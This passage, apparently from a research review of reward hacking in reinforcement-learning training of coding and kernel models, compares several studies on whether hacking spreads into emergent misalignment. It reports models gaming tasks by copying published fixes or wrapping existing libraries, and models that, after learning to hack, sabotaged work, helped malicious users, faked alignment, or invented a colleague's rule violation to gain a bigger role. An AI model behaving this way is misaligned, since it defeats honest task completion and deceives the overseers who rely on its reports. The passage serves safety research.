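A model may still be able to find an existing answer. In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 Max mostly did this by searching the web for the published fix. When a task asked Yudelson and Ivanov's models to reimplement part of a library, they imported the original and put a thin wrapper around it, which is even closer to a fallback hack. The argument therefore applies best to tasks that nobody has solved publicly and that no installed software can do.

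Longer training gives a rare hack more time to appear and spread, but it also gives the model time to get better at solving the task honestly and the developers time to fix the harness. Kevin's 40 training steps aren't enough to tell which effect would be larger in a frontier run.

### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

None of the kernel projects reports testing whether a model that learned to hack also became less honest or safe elsewhere. Other researchers have tested this, because narrow training on bad behaviour can make a model harmful in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

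The most worrying result comes from a study Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic told models about possible hacks, through prompts or specially written documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from its real production training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the models that learned to hack also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Anthropic could reduce the effect by preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable (inoculation prompting).

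Later experiments on open models gave mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the set-up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny (2026) built a smaller version in *Shallow Beliefs*. Yudelson and Ivanov left out the hints and documents.

| Study | Models | How they learned about hacks | Wider misalignment |
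|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude | Prompts or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B; gpt-oss-20B and 120B | Prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with documents in some runs | Clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5; gpt-oss-120B | Trial and error in training | Almost none |

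Golechha and colleagues' results are the most relevant to mid-sized models. In one of their tests, a model working as a trading assistant can invent a rule violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. After learning to hack, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this in 65% of cases, and a second run of the same recipe ended at 39%. Scores on most other measures of misalignment were much lower. The comparison model, which trained on the same tasks with no working hacks available, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so hacking may not explain the whole effect in the 7-billion-parameter models.

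Jose and Stastny's runs lasted 24 steps, which was shorter than Kevin's. Llama became more misaligned only in the runs where it learned to hack. The inoculation prompt reduced its misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so whether they work may depend on the model or the training set-up.

Jose and Stastny also tried training the model in advance on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably about hacking. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were higher, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents. The model's statements about hacking therefore poorly predicted how the training would affect it.

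Yudelson and Ivanov found that hacking spread to some new tasks, particularly coding tasks similar to those in training. The models often tried one exploit and gave up if it failed. They showed almost no increase in sabotage, deception or other broader misalignment, although gpt-oss-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called hacking dangerous and forbade it. Hacking fell briefly and then returned, but results on the broader misalignment tests hardly changed.

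The kernel projects are closer to this experiment than to the others, because their models mostly found hacks by trial and error. That makes narrow hacking the more likely outcome, but the Olmo results show that models of this size can develop wider problems under other conditions. Researchers could run the same misalignment tests on the public AutoTriton and Dr. Kernel models and on their base models. A better test would use a model trained without a hack check, such as the AutoTriton version that wrote 25 answers without a kernel.

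Even a reassuring result wouldn't settle the question for frontier models. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests directly for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
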